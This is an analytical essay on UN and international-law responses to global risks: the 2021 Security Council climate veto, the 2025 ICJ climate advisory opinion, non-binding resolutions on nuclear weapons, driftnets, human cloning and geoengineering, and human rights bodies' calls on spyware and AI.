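On 13 December 2021, twelve Council members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021). Russia's veto defeated it.

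Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, objected to a "generic, automatic connection" between climate change and security. He said it would distract the Council from the real causes of wars and require peacekeepers to make scientific judgments after brief training. He also called the approach a "ticking time bomb", because climate change affects every country and the Council could use it as a pretext to put almost any of them on its agenda. This last objection does not fit the draft well, because the report it requested would have covered only places already on the agenda. Nine members can also add a country by a procedural vote, with or without a climate resolution.

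India's ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, asked what the Council could do that states could not do under the climate convention, where they all take part and decide by consensus. He suspected the purpose was to let a few states, including some of the largest historical emitters, decide without most developing countries. He also accused rich countries of using the security debate to hide their failure to deliver promised climate finance.

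The draft took no decisions away from the climate convention, and it acknowledged the convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement as the primary forums for negotiation. India's argument is stronger as a warning about later resolutions. Once the Council had accepted in general terms that climate change endangers peace, binding measures would have been easier to propose. But they would still have needed a new vote, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

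China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that climate change could affect peace but that how it did so was "far from clear". He thought droughts, food shortages and the unfair distribution of resources were more direct causes of conflict. He also suggested that the Council set up a mechanism to monitor whether developed countries kept their climate promises. That would have given the Council a larger role in climate policy than anything in the draft, so he may have meant it mainly as a criticism of the sponsors.

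Ireland replied that the draft dealt with climate-related risks in existing conflicts, "no more, no less". Niger's representative asked why the Council had adopted resolutions on COVID-19 when the World Health Organization already existed. The question was fair, since Russia and China had both voted for the COVID-19 resolution in 2020.

Nebenzia said after the vote that the sponsors had ignored the 80 countries that did not support the draft. He was counting every UN member that had not sponsored it, including Kenya and Viet Nam, which both voted in favour. Kenya's ambassador explained that his government had not sponsored the draft because it wanted consensus, and complained that some of the draft's strongest supporters had helped to weaken climate commitments at the UN conference in Glasgow the month before.

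The veto did not end the Council's practice of asking the UN and governments to consider the effects of climate change in particular conflicts, such as those in Somalia, Mali, Iraq and the Lake Chad basin. China said the Council should continue this practice. Russia, China and India had proposed a separate resolution covering climate change, terrorism and poverty, but only in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara.

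### A new human right and what states said about it

Two months before the veto, the Human Rights Council had used stronger language about climate change. The preamble to its Resolution 48/13, *The human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment* (2021), placed climate change among the "most pressing and serious threats" to people's ability to enjoy their rights, including the right to life. Paragraph 1 recognised a clean, healthy and sustainable environment as a human right. The resolution passed by 43 votes to 0 on 8 October 2021, with China, India, Japan and Russia abstaining.

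The resolution gave governments little to do. The Human Rights Council encouraged them to share good practices and adopt suitable policies. It affirmed that promoting the right requires full implementation of environmental treaties, which already bound their parties. It also noted that more than 155 states had recognised some form of the right in international agreements or in national constitutions, laws or policies, and it invited the General Assembly to consider the matter.

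The UN General Assembly recognised the right to a healthy environment in Resolution 76/300 on 28 July 2022, by 161 votes to 0 with 8 abstentions. It called on states, international organisations and businesses to "scale up efforts" to ensure a healthy environment for all, according to the IISD's *UNGA Recognizes Human Right to Clean, Healthy and Sustainable Environment*. Costa Rica, which introduced the resolution, hoped it would lead countries without such a right to change their constitutions or environmental laws.

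The vote makes the agreement look wider than it was. The record of the UN General Assembly's *97th plenary meeting* (2022) contains a long series of statements in which governments limited what their votes meant:

| State | Vote | Position it stated |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | For | Assembly resolutions do not bind, and the right has not become customary law |
| United States | For | The text expresses "moral and political aspirations" and changes no law |
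| Norway | For | The recognition has no legal effect and "cannot be used as a legal argument" |
| New Zealand | For | The resolution is not evidence of a new customary rule; new rights need a treaty |
| Pakistan | For | This is a political resolution, not a legal affirmation of the right |
| India | For | It dissociated itself from paragraph 1 |
| Russia | Abstained | States can recognise a new right only through treaties |
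| China | Abstained | States do not agree on the right's definition or scope |

India's position was the oddest, because paragraph 1 is the one that recognises the right. Several governments also complained that nobody had defined "clean", "healthy" or "sustainable". Britain's representative said people therefore could not know what they could claim from the state, and the state could not know what protection it owed them. Others regretted that the text omitted common but differentiated responsibilities.

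These statements weaken the resolution as evidence of customary international law. A vote of 161 to 0 would normally suggest that states consider a right legally binding, but some states that voted in favour said they did not. The vote is still some evidence, since most of the 161 gave no explanation and many already had the right in their own law. Norway's explanation of its own vote could not prevent a court from considering the resolution.

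### The question for the World Court

Meanwhile, a group of Pacific island law students, Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change (PISFCC), had been campaigning for an advisory opinion on climate change, and the government of Vanuatu took up the idea. PISFCC counts a core group of 18 countries behind the request and 132 co-sponsors (*UNGA Resolution*). The General Assembly adopted Resolution 77/276 by consensus on 29 March 2023 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Requesting International Court of Justice Provide Advisory Opinion*, 2023). The Secretary-General sent it to the Court on 12 April (International Court of Justice, *Request for Advisory Opinion*, 2023).

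In the resolution, the General Assembly asked the Court what obligations states have under international law to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and what legal consequences follow if they cause significant harm, especially to small islands. It did not ask whether climate change threatened peace. It directed the Court to the UN Charter, the climate treaties, the law of the sea, the main human rights treaties and the duty to prevent harm to the environment.

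This avoided both obstacles the sponsors had met in the Security Council. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and governments could support the request without accepting a new duty, because the judges would only state what the existing duties were. A government that thought it had few obligations could join the consensus and argue its case in The Hague. Many did so, with record participation by states and international organisations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025).

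### What the Court held

The Court delivered its opinion on 23 July 2025. It was the Court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion in almost 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law. Judges from China, India and the United States joined it, although they do not represent their governments. The International Court of Justice (2025) called climate change an "urgent and existential threat", which is stronger than anything the Security Council has said about it. The judges based the obligations on treaties and customary law, and the description itself created no duty.

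Under the Paris Agreement, each party must prepare, submit and update a national climate plan, known as a nationally determined contribution. The Court treated this as an obligation of result, so a government that submits no plan is in breach however hard it tried. The Court also held that governments have limited discretion over what their plans contain, because the plans together must be capable of achieving the agreement's aims. Many governments had assumed that they could put whatever they liked in them.

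Carrying out the plan is an obligation of conduct. A state that misses its target has not necessarily broken the law, but it must have acted with due diligence, the care reasonably expected of a government in its position. Most of the duties in the opinion are obligations of conduct, as the German legal blog Verfassungsblog notes.

The Court also relied on the customary rule that a state must not let activities under its control cause significant harm to the environment of other states. States must "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent such harm, according to the opinion as quoted by the University of Auckland. The rule goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which the United States won compensation from Canada for damage caused by fumes from a Canadian smelter. The Court had restated it in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

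This rule was harder to apply to the climate than to a smelter, because no single factory or country causes global warming. The judges reasoned that the risk comes from emissions building up over time, and that states must therefore cooperate to prevent it as well as control their own emissions. Customary law applies to all states, so a government cannot escape this duty by staying out of the Paris Agreement or leaving it.

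The Court described the standard of due diligence as "stringent" for both the treaty duty and the customary one. The standard still depends on a state's circumstances, so a rich country with large emissions has to do more than a poor one with small emissions. This makes common but differentiated responsibilities part of the legal test. A government's measures have to be reasonable given the science and what it could have done, and its own claim that it did its best is not enough.

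The opinion also strengthened the right that the Assembly had recognised in 2022. The judges concluded that the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment is essential for the enjoyment of other human rights, because they found it difficult to see how states could guarantee rights such as life and health without protecting it. They did not expressly say that it had become a separate rule of customary law, so states such as Britain and the United States can still deny that it has. But this denial now helps them less, because the Court connected the right to human rights treaties that they have ratified.

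### Governments and private companies

Companies produce much of the world's greenhouse gas, but the Court addressed its opinion to states. It said that Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement requires governments to take domestic measures that include "activities carried out by private actors". Van Asselt (2025), in *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, traces this passage to a climate change opinion that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave a year earlier. The Court found a similar duty in customary law, under which states should adopt rules designed to achieve "deep, rapid, and sustained reductions" in emissions.

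A state may break the law by failing to regulate the emissions of companies on its territory, though it is not automatically responsible for everything they emit. In paragraph 428, which another commentary from the University of Auckland quotes, the Court gave the example of a government that does not take "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private emissions. The Court also said that a state might commit a wrongful act by granting fossil fuel exploration licences or fossil fuel subsidies.

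This resembles Resolution 1540, in which the Security Council regulated private laboratories and exporters indirectly by ordering governments to pass laws. The Court's opinion is less precise than the resolution, which specifies the conduct to prohibit, because it leaves each government to work out which rules would be strict enough. The Court also did not impose duties on companies directly. Van Asselt notes that it paid them little attention overall, though the Auckland commentary identifies an advantage in keeping the pressure on governments.

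### Using the opinion against a state

The opinion does not bind states, but the treaties and customary rules it interprets do. A government that rejects the opinion therefore has to argue that the 15 judges misread the law, not merely that the opinion is advisory. The Court also held that the duties are owed to the international community as a whole, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in *A landmark climate verdict*. This lets a state demand that another stop breaking them even if it has suffered no particular damage itself.

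Compensation is more difficult, because a state seeking it has to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the other state's wrongful conduct and its own loss. The Court thought such a link could be shown even though many countries contribute to global warming, and said that an injured state could bring a claim against one of them without suing all the others. It did not decide whether any country had broken the law, or how much any country must cut its emissions.

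National courts are one place to settle such questions. In February 2026 ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law charity, published notes for lawyers that sort the opinion by topic and match passages to existing types of climate case, including "government framework cases", which challenge a state's climate policy as a whole. The notes show how campaigners want judges to use the opinion, but national judges do not have to follow it. Its weight depends partly on the place of international law in each country's legal system. It is likely to be most useful where judges already have a law or constitutional right to apply and need to decide how much care the government owed.

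The General Assembly can also endorse the opinion and urge states to comply, but only as a recommendation.

The Court thus found that states have duties on climate change, a subject on which the Security Council had refused even to ask for a report. It could do so because states had spent more than 30 years making climate treaties, and the rule against cross-border environmental harm was older still. Judges asked about a danger with few treaties of its own, such as AI, would have to rely much more on general rules. The Council, by contrast, can create a duty that no treaty contains, if its members agree.

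There is also no procedure for enforcing an advisory opinion. To get a binding judgment from the World Court, a state would have to sue another state that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has accepted that jurisdiction in general, and with exceptions. The others can be sued only where a particular treaty allows it or they agree to the case. Any permanent member could then veto an attempt to have the Security Council enforce the judgment.

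## Technologies condemned in non-binding texts: nuclear weapons, driftnets, human cloning and climate engineering

The General Assembly cannot order states to give up a technology, and environmental treaty conferences usually cannot either, but both have condemned technologies, with very different results. In 1961 the Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons a crime, but the nuclear powers kept their arsenals and plans for using them. In 1991 it called for an end to fishing with large driftnets on the high seas, and most of the fleets stopped within about a year. Its 2005 declaration against human cloning changed little, and a 2010 treaty decision on climate engineering has had only a modest effect on experiments.

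The driftnet resolution was not binding either. But Japan, the main fishing nation concerned, had agreed to stop before the Assembly adopted the resolution, and the United States threatened to ban fish imports from countries that carried on.

### The 1961 declaration on nuclear weapons

In Resolution 1653 of 24 November 1961, the UN General Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter, international law and "the laws of humanity". It said that any state using them would be "committing a crime against mankind and civilization". The Assembly reasoned that the suffering would be indiscriminate and would reach peoples who had no part in the war. It also cited earlier agreements, from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, that prohibited weapons causing unnecessary suffering.

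The declaration covered only the use of nuclear weapons, not their production, testing or possession, and it named no court to try the crime. Its one practical step was to ask the Secretary-General to consult governments about holding a conference to sign a convention against use. This suggested that its supporters thought the existing law needed strengthening.

The official record, *Declaration on the prohibition of the use of nuclear and thermo-nuclear weapons* (1961), gives the vote as 55 to 20, with 26 abstentions. The 55 votes in favour came from just over half of the 103 members, but from more than two-thirds of those present and voting, because abstentions do not count as votes. The committee had approved the draft by a slightly wider margin, 60 to 16 with 25 abstentions, according to the record of the *1063rd Plenary Meeting* (1961).

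Of the four states that then had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union voted for the declaration, and Britain, France and the United States voted against it. No member of NATO supported it. Less than four weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had tested the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The declaration did not cover tests, so the Soviet vote was consistent with its wording, but it is hard to believe that Soviet leaders regarded their own arsenal as unusable.

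### When an Assembly resolution is evidence of law

In December 1994 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. By then the Assembly had adopted many resolutions repeating the 1961 declaration. Some governments argued that these resolutions showed that customary law prohibited the use of nuclear weapons.

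The argument turned on *opinio juris*, the belief of states that the law requires what they do. In paragraph 70 of its advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996) said that Assembly resolutions "may sometimes have normative value" even though they do not bind. They can help to prove that a rule exists or that *opinio juris* is emerging. To decide whether a particular resolution does so, one has to examine:

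- its content;
- the conditions in which the Assembly adopted it;
- whether states believe that it expresses a legal rule.

A resolution can be evidence of what states believe the law to be, and a series of resolutions can also show this belief, known as *opinio juris*, developing gradually. A large majority is weak evidence if the text only expresses a hope or if the governments voting for it deny that they are stating law. The disclaimers at the 2022 vote on a healthy environment therefore mattered, and the same test applies to the Assembly's later votes on autonomous weapons.

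In paragraph 71, the Court noted that the Assembly had adopted several of the nuclear resolutions with substantial numbers of votes against and abstentions. It found that the resolutions were a clear sign of "deep concern", but that so many states had withheld support that they did not establish *opinio juris* that using nuclear weapons was illegal.

The Court gave its second reason in paragraph 72. In 1961, the Assembly had applied general rules of war to nuclear weapons. The Court inferred that the Assembly knew of no specific customary rule against the weapons, since it could have cited one.

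This inference is sound, but it does not fully answer the governments that relied on the resolutions. They had told the Court that the Assembly was merely applying older rules, such as the ban on weapons that cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians. If those rules already made using nuclear weapons illegal, votes against the resolutions could not change that. The Court considered this argument separately and partly accepted it. It found that using the weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict (*Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, 1996), but could not say whether this held in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it.

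The third reason was deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The Court said in paragraph 73 that the yearly resolutions showed that a very large part of the international community wanted a specific ban. But it found that continuing tensions between this "nascent *opinio juris*" and strong adherence to deterrence were preventing a customary rule from emerging.

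This arguably lets a few armed states block a rule that most of the world wants. The usual defence is that custom consists partly of practice, and only states that have a weapon can show restraint in using it. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the Court also said that the practice behind a new rule should include states whose interests are "specially affected". But nuclear war would affect nearly everyone, as the Assembly pointed out in 1961, so states without the weapons could claim to be specially affected too. The defence is therefore stronger for technologies that mainly affect their users than for ones that endanger everyone.

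No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some governments told the Court that this showed states believed such use was illegal, while others said that circumstances justifying use had not arisen. The judges found the international community "profoundly divided" on this question. The record of non-use is also poor evidence that Resolution 1653 worked, since states had already gone 16 years without using nuclear weapons when the Assembly voted.

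### The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons

Supporters of a ban eventually got a binding text by negotiating a treaty without the nuclear powers. On 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty goes much further than the 1961 declaration, barring its parties from developing, testing, making, possessing, stationing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from helping anyone else to do so. It took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

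None of the nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. NATO members have also stayed out, as have Australia, Japan and South Korea, which rely on American protection. The treaty therefore does not require any of these states to give up anything.

Britain, France and the United States said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join the treaty. They also rejected any claim that it reflected or contributed to the development of customary law. They had a legal reason to object, because a state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming is generally not bound by it.

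Comparing the 1961 vote with the treaty's current membership suggests that governments' positions have depended more on their defence policies than on their view of the law. India voted to call the use of nuclear weapons a crime and later built them. Japan, Poland, Hungary and Romania also voted in favour, but all four now rely on American nuclear protection and remain outside the treaty. South Africa voted against the declaration, secretly built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and later joined the treaty. Ireland and New Zealand also voted against the declaration and later joined the treaty.

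### Driftnets: a call that most fleets obeyed

Driftnets hang in the water like curtains and catch much of what swims into them. In the 1980s, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese boats used them in the Pacific to catch squid, salmon and tuna, but the nets also drowned dolphins, seabirds and turtles. The UN General Assembly noted in *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1989) that the nets could be 48 kilometres long or more.

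In that first resolution, the Assembly recommended a moratorium by the end of June 1992, with an exception for regions where states took effective conservation measures based on sound statistics. By late 1991 the Assembly expressed "deep concern" about reports that driftnet fishing was expanding despite its resolutions, and about attempts to expand it in the Indian Ocean.

The Assembly adopted a firmer text, Resolution 46/215, without a vote on 20 December 1991. In this second text, *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1991), it called for three steps:

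- cut driftnet fishing on the high seas by half by 30 June 1992, for example by using fewer boats and shorter nets;
- keep the fishing out of new areas and shrink the existing ones;
- put a full moratorium into effect on all the high seas by 31 December 1992.

The Assembly still used the verb "calls upon", but the steps it called for were easy to check. It had also removed the exception and placed the burden of proof on the fleets, noting in the preamble that the evidence had not shown that the harm could be "fully prevented". It called for the moratorium while accepting that fishing communities would suffer economically.

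The Assembly encouraged "all members of the international community" to act "individually and collectively" against driftnet fishing. The wording was broad enough to include Taiwan, which had a large fleet but no UN seat. The Assembly also invited governments, campaign groups and scientific institutions to report violations to the Secretary-General, so reporting did not depend only on the states whose boats were fishing.

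The Assembly did not say how long a driftnet had to be to count as "large-scale". Pacific governments had already set a threshold in the 1989 Wellington Convention, which came into force in May 1991 and classed any driftnet longer than 2.5 kilometres as long. Large-scale driftnet fishing had already stopped in the South Pacific by the time of the resolution, and the Assembly welcomed this as ahead of schedule.

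Fisheries bodies also helped gather the evidence. The North Pacific fleets carried observers under agreements with the United States and Canada. Scientists reviewed the data in Canada in June 1991 and presented the findings in Tokyo that November, at a symposium under the International North Pacific Fisheries Commission. Japan, the leading user of the technology, announced the same month that it would end its high-seas driftnet fishing. The resolution thus recorded a commitment that Japan had just made.

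### American trade pressure

Japan made that commitment when American law already allowed trade sanctions over driftnet fishing. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the president could ban fish imports from a country whose citizens undermined an international conservation programme. In 1987 Congress told the administration to seek agreements with the North Pacific fishing nations on driftnet monitoring and enforcement, and made those that refused eligible for import bans under the amendment. South Korea and Taiwan signed agreements in 1989, only after they had missed the deadline and formally become eligible for sanctions.

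In November 1992, two months before the moratorium was due, Congress went further and in effect attached penalties to the UN recommendation. The High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act requires the government to identify countries whose boats use large driftnets on the high seas and to refuse those boats access to American ports. If a country does not agree within 90 days to stop, the president must ban imports of its fish, fish products and sport fishing equipment. The act used the 2.5-kilometre limit from the Pacific treaty.

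Japan, South Korea and Taiwan closed their high-seas driftnet fisheries around the deadline, and patrols dealt with many of the remaining boats. In 1993 China and the United States signed an agreement on carrying out Resolution 46/215. Under the agreement, Chinese officials travel on American coastguard ships and can act against boats flying the Chinese flag. Some illegal driftnet fishing continued, and as late as 2018 an American cutter caught a Chinese vessel, the *Run Da*, in the North Pacific with a driftnet and a cargo of salmon.

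The Assembly itself reaffirmed the moratorium in *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing; unauthorized fishing in zones of national jurisdiction* (1996) and urged authorities that had not yet acted to do so. Fisheries bodies turned the moratorium into rules that bound their members. For example, the Atlantic tuna commission banned driftnets for large migratory fish in the Mediterranean in 2003, and the Indian Ocean tuna commission banned large driftnets on the high seas in 2009.

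The two main places where compliance was poor help explain why it was good elsewhere. Italian boats kept catching swordfish with long driftnets in the Mediterranean, although Italy had accepted the UN moratorium and a binding 1992 European Community rule limited nets to 2.5 kilometres. In 1996, after an American court ordered the US government to identify Italy under the 1992 act, Italy promised a serious programme to convert its fleet. Some boats kept using the long nets for years afterwards.

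Fisheries scientists and conservation groups report that Iranian and Pakistani boats in the north-western Indian Ocean continued to use nets far over the limit. American trade threats had little effect on Iran, which was already under American sanctions for other reasons. Many of these fishers are also poor, and replacing their gear would be expensive.

### Human cloning: a text with two meanings

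Most governments supported a ban on reproductive cloning, meaning the creation of a cloned baby. They disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which researchers create a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and do not place it in a womb. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning both kinds. After four years of argument, the Assembly abandoned the idea of a treaty and adopted a declaration instead.

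On 8 March 2005 the Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning (Resolution 59/280) by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 states were absent, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it. The Assembly called on states to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life.

In the declaration on human cloning, "inasmuch as" can mean either "because" or "to the extent that". If it means "because", all human cloning violates human dignity and states should ban it. If it means "to the extent that", a government may permit forms it considers compatible with human dignity. Both readings appear in the United Nations' published record of the debate. Britain voted no because it thought people could read the text as a call for a total ban. South Africa, which abstained, called the language "deliberately ambiguous"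 and said therapeutic cloning was consistent with the declaration because it aimed to protect human life.

Most of the countries doing or planning this research voted against the declaration, and several said they would continue. Britain called it a "weak, non-binding political statement" that would not affect its support for stem cell research. South Korea and India said their approaches would not change, and China said it would continue to allow therapeutic cloning under strict controls. George W. Bush's administration nevertheless claimed the vote as a victory, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

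After the vote, governments largely acted on the positions they had stated. Two months later, scientists in Newcastle announced that they had produced a cloned human embryo under a British licence issued the year before. Spain, which had voted no, passed a law in 2007 allowing this kind of research. South Korea withdrew the licence of its best-known cloning researcher, Hwang Woo-suk, in 2006, but for faking his results.

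Some supporters of the declaration did not follow it either, at least on the stricter reading. Australia voted yes and legalised therapeutic cloning the following year. The United States had led the campaign for a total ban, but Congress never passed a domestic one, and in 2013 scientists in Oregon became the first to obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos. Norway, by contrast, banned both kinds of cloning in its own law but voted no because the text had not achieved consensus.

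Interest in therapeutic cloning declined mainly because researchers in Japan and the United States found a way in 2007 to turn ordinary human cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. No birth of a cloned human has been confirmed, but that does not show that the declaration worked. Many countries had already banned reproductive cloning, and experiments on animals had shown that it was dangerous.

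Under the Court's 1996 test, the declaration is almost no evidence of a customary rule against therapeutic cloning. Its wording is ambiguous, a large minority opposed the declaration, and many governments denied that it bound them. The debate is better evidence of agreement against reproductive cloning, which speakers on both sides condemned. Singapore's representative said there was "still unanimity" on banning it. Governments had lost the chance to put this agreement in a treaty by insisting on a wider ban.

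### Climate engineering: guidance that campaigners call a moratorium

Climate engineering, or geoengineering, means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale. Some methods would reflect sunlight, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Others would remove carbon dioxide from the air, for instance by adding iron to the ocean to feed plankton. In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting plants, animals and ecosystems, addressed these methods in paragraph 8(w) of Decision X/33. Almost every state belongs to the convention, but the United States has never ratified it.

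Campaigners usually describe the paragraph as a moratorium. The core of it does resemble one, since it asks governments to ensure that no geoengineering "that may affect biodiversity" takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and someone has properly considered the risks. But the full text, which the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces, contains several qualifications:

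- the parties only "invite" governments "to consider the guidance";
- governments are to do so "according to national circumstances and priorities";
- the restriction applies in the absence of effective global controls on geoengineering;
- small research studies "in a controlled setting" are exempt if they are scientifically justified and researchers assess the environmental effects beforehand.

A footnote to the decision makes its scope harder to determine. The footnote defines geoengineering as any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight or increases the removal of carbon from the air "on a large scale that may affect biodiversity", except for capturing carbon at fossil fuel plants before it is released. Read literally, this could cover enormous tree plantations, which many governments encourage, but might not cover a single balloon releasing a few kilograms of sulphur, because the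 scale is too small. The decision also does not say whether a "controlled setting" has to be a laboratory or can include a carefully monitored part of the atmosphere.

In 2012 the parties reaffirmed the text and noted that no single method met basic standards of effectiveness, safety and affordability. They also noted that there was no common understanding of which body should regulate the subject. The convention's staff asked governments in 2013 and 2015 what they had done to carry out paragraph 8(w). In a later decision, reproduced in InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*, the parties recalled that customary law and the precautionary approach were relevant but formed "an incomplete basis for global regulation". The 2025 climate opinion clarified the customary duty to prevent environmental harm but gave no detailed rules for such experiments.

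At their 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, the parties reaffirmed the paragraph by consensus and urged one another to ensure its implementation. The campaign group ETC Group (2024) argues that this went further than the original decision. "Urges" is stronger than "invites", but the paragraph to be implemented is still an invitation to consider guidance, so the new verb adds political pressure more than legal content.

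### What happened to the experiments

Small experiments have continued, and when one was stopped, local opposition was often the reason. In 2012 a company working with an Indigenous village put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off western Canada, hoping to increase salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. This was probably the clearest conflict with paragraph 8(w), because Canada is a party and the project was neither small nor controlled. The Canadian authorities investigated it under domestic rules on dumping at sea rather than under paragraph 8(w).

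In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to test balloon equipment in northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight after objections from environmental groups and from the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a cloud-brightening study that involved spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier. The United States was not a party to the convention, and the city council was mainly concerned that nobody had consulted it properly.

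Mexico is the best example of the decision's influence. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, said that in 2022 it had launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide from the Baja California peninsula. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments, citing the convention's moratorium among its reasons. The company moved its launches to the United States. The non-binding decision helped a government that already wanted to act, but it could not stop the launches in the United States.

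Other parties have read the research exemption broadly. Australian scientists have tested cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef since 2020. In 2025 a British government agency announced £57 million for research on cooling the Earth, including small outdoor trials. Both governments can argue that the exemption covers such trials. No country has carried out solar geoengineering on a scale that would affect the global climate, but none is known to have been about to do so in 2010.

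Governments have agreed on little more than this. At the UN Environment Assembly in early 2024, they failed to agree even on an expert group to assess solar geoengineering. African states wanted the resolution to recognise calls for a moratorium, while the United States wanted a very different outcome, according to *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*.

### Why the driftnet resolution worked better

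| | Nuclear weapons (1961) | Driftnets (1991) | Human cloning (2005) | Climate engineering (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Clear on use, silent on possession | Clear steps and dates, but no net length | Two possible meanings | Several qualifications and a vague research exemption |
| Support | 55 to 20, with 26 abstentions | No vote | 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions | Consensus of the parties, without the United States |
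| States using the technology | One of four voted yes | Japan agreed beforehand; others followed under pressure | Most voted no | Some are parties; the United States is not |
| Outside enforcement | None | Import bans, port closures, patrols and fisheries bodies | None | None at international level |

Four cases are too few to separate these factors with any confidence, particularly since the driftnet resolution had most of them in its favour. But the earlier driftnet resolutions show that broad support and a deadline were not enough. The Assembly had also adopted them by consensus, and the first already contained a deadline, yet fishing expanded. Between 1989 and 1991 the evidence improved, the Assembly removed the exception, and Japan came under growing American pressure.

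Japan agreed to stop while facing possible import bans, so its consent is hard to distinguish from that pressure. Italy's case suggests that pressure mattered more than consent. Its government had accepted the moratorium and was legally bound by a European limit, but it acted seriously only when its exports were at risk.

Trade pressure would probably have worked less well on the other technologies. Driftnet fishing was a small part of the Japanese economy, the boats could switch to other gear, and aircraft could spot the nets at sea. Nuclear powers believe their survival may depend on their weapons, and the largest of these countries could retaliate against trade sanctions. A cloning laboratory is much easier to hide than a net many kilometres long. A country that regarded solar geoengineering as its last defence against deadly heat might accept heavy trade losses.

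Precise wording still helped, because American officials could check whether a country had stopped driftnet fishing by a given date. An official would have had to decide what the cloning declaration meant before applying it in this way. The UN's backing also made the import bans look less like protectionism, which was useful in 1991 because a trade panel had just ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna imposed to protect dolphins.

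When enforcement relies on one powerful country, that country may enforce the rule selectively. The US government was reluctant to act against Italy, an ally, and did so only after conservation groups sued the government.

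## Surveillance tools, neurotechnology and AI in the human rights bodies

UN human rights bodies have asked governments to stop selling spyware, suspend high-risk uses of AI and hold back autonomous weapons. None of these requests binds states, and no worldwide moratorium has followed. The request on autonomous weapons carries the most legal weight, because the experts who made it were interpreting a treaty that more than 170 states have joined. In autumn 2026 the UN's human rights chief warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution on AI alone.

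### What a threat to human rights means

When a UN body calls a technology a threat to human rights, it is warning that governments or companies are likely to use the technology in ways that violate them. The warning does not give the body power to issue orders, but states have already promised by treaty to protect most of those rights.

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. According to *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, a government may interfere with privacy only if a law sets out the circumstances in detail. The interference must also serve a legitimate purpose, be necessary and proportionate, and be the least intrusive option available.

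Under this test, police may well be allowed to tap one suspect's phone with a warrant, but almost certainly not to copy every phone at a demonstration. UN bodies therefore tend to condemn uses of a technology more than the technology itself, which lets a government reply that its own use is lawful.

The Covenant also requires states to protect people from private companies, for example by passing privacy laws. Under guiding principles that the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies have only a "responsibility to respect" human rights, which is not a legal duty.

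Warnings about technology come from four main sources:

| Source | Who issues it | Force for states |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council resolutions | The Council's 47 member governments | Recommendations |
| Reports and appeals | The High Commissioner, or independent experts whom the Council appoints | None |
| General comments | Committees of experts whom the parties to a treaty elect | Not binding, but they interpret a binding treaty |
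| UNESCO recommendations | The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture | The content does not bind, but states must report on what they have done |

### The calls to stop selling spyware

Spyware secretly takes over a phone or computer. The best-known program, Pegasus, can read messages and switch on a phone's microphone. The Israeli company NSO Group sells it to governments.

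In 2019 David Kaye, the Council's independent expert on freedom of expression, asked states to halt the export, sale and use of privately made surveillance tools until human rights safeguards were in place. According to OHCHR, Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, also called for a freeze on export licences in 2020. Several of the Council's experts repeated the call for a moratorium in August 2021, a month after an international group of news organisations reported that NSO's customers had selected journalists, activists and politicians as possible targets.

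Many exporting countries already required a licence for such software, so in principle their officials could carry out the request simply by no longer issuing licences. But the experts could not compel governments to comply, and very few governments supported the idea. Costa Rica, which was not a significant exporter, was the first to support it publicly, in 2022.

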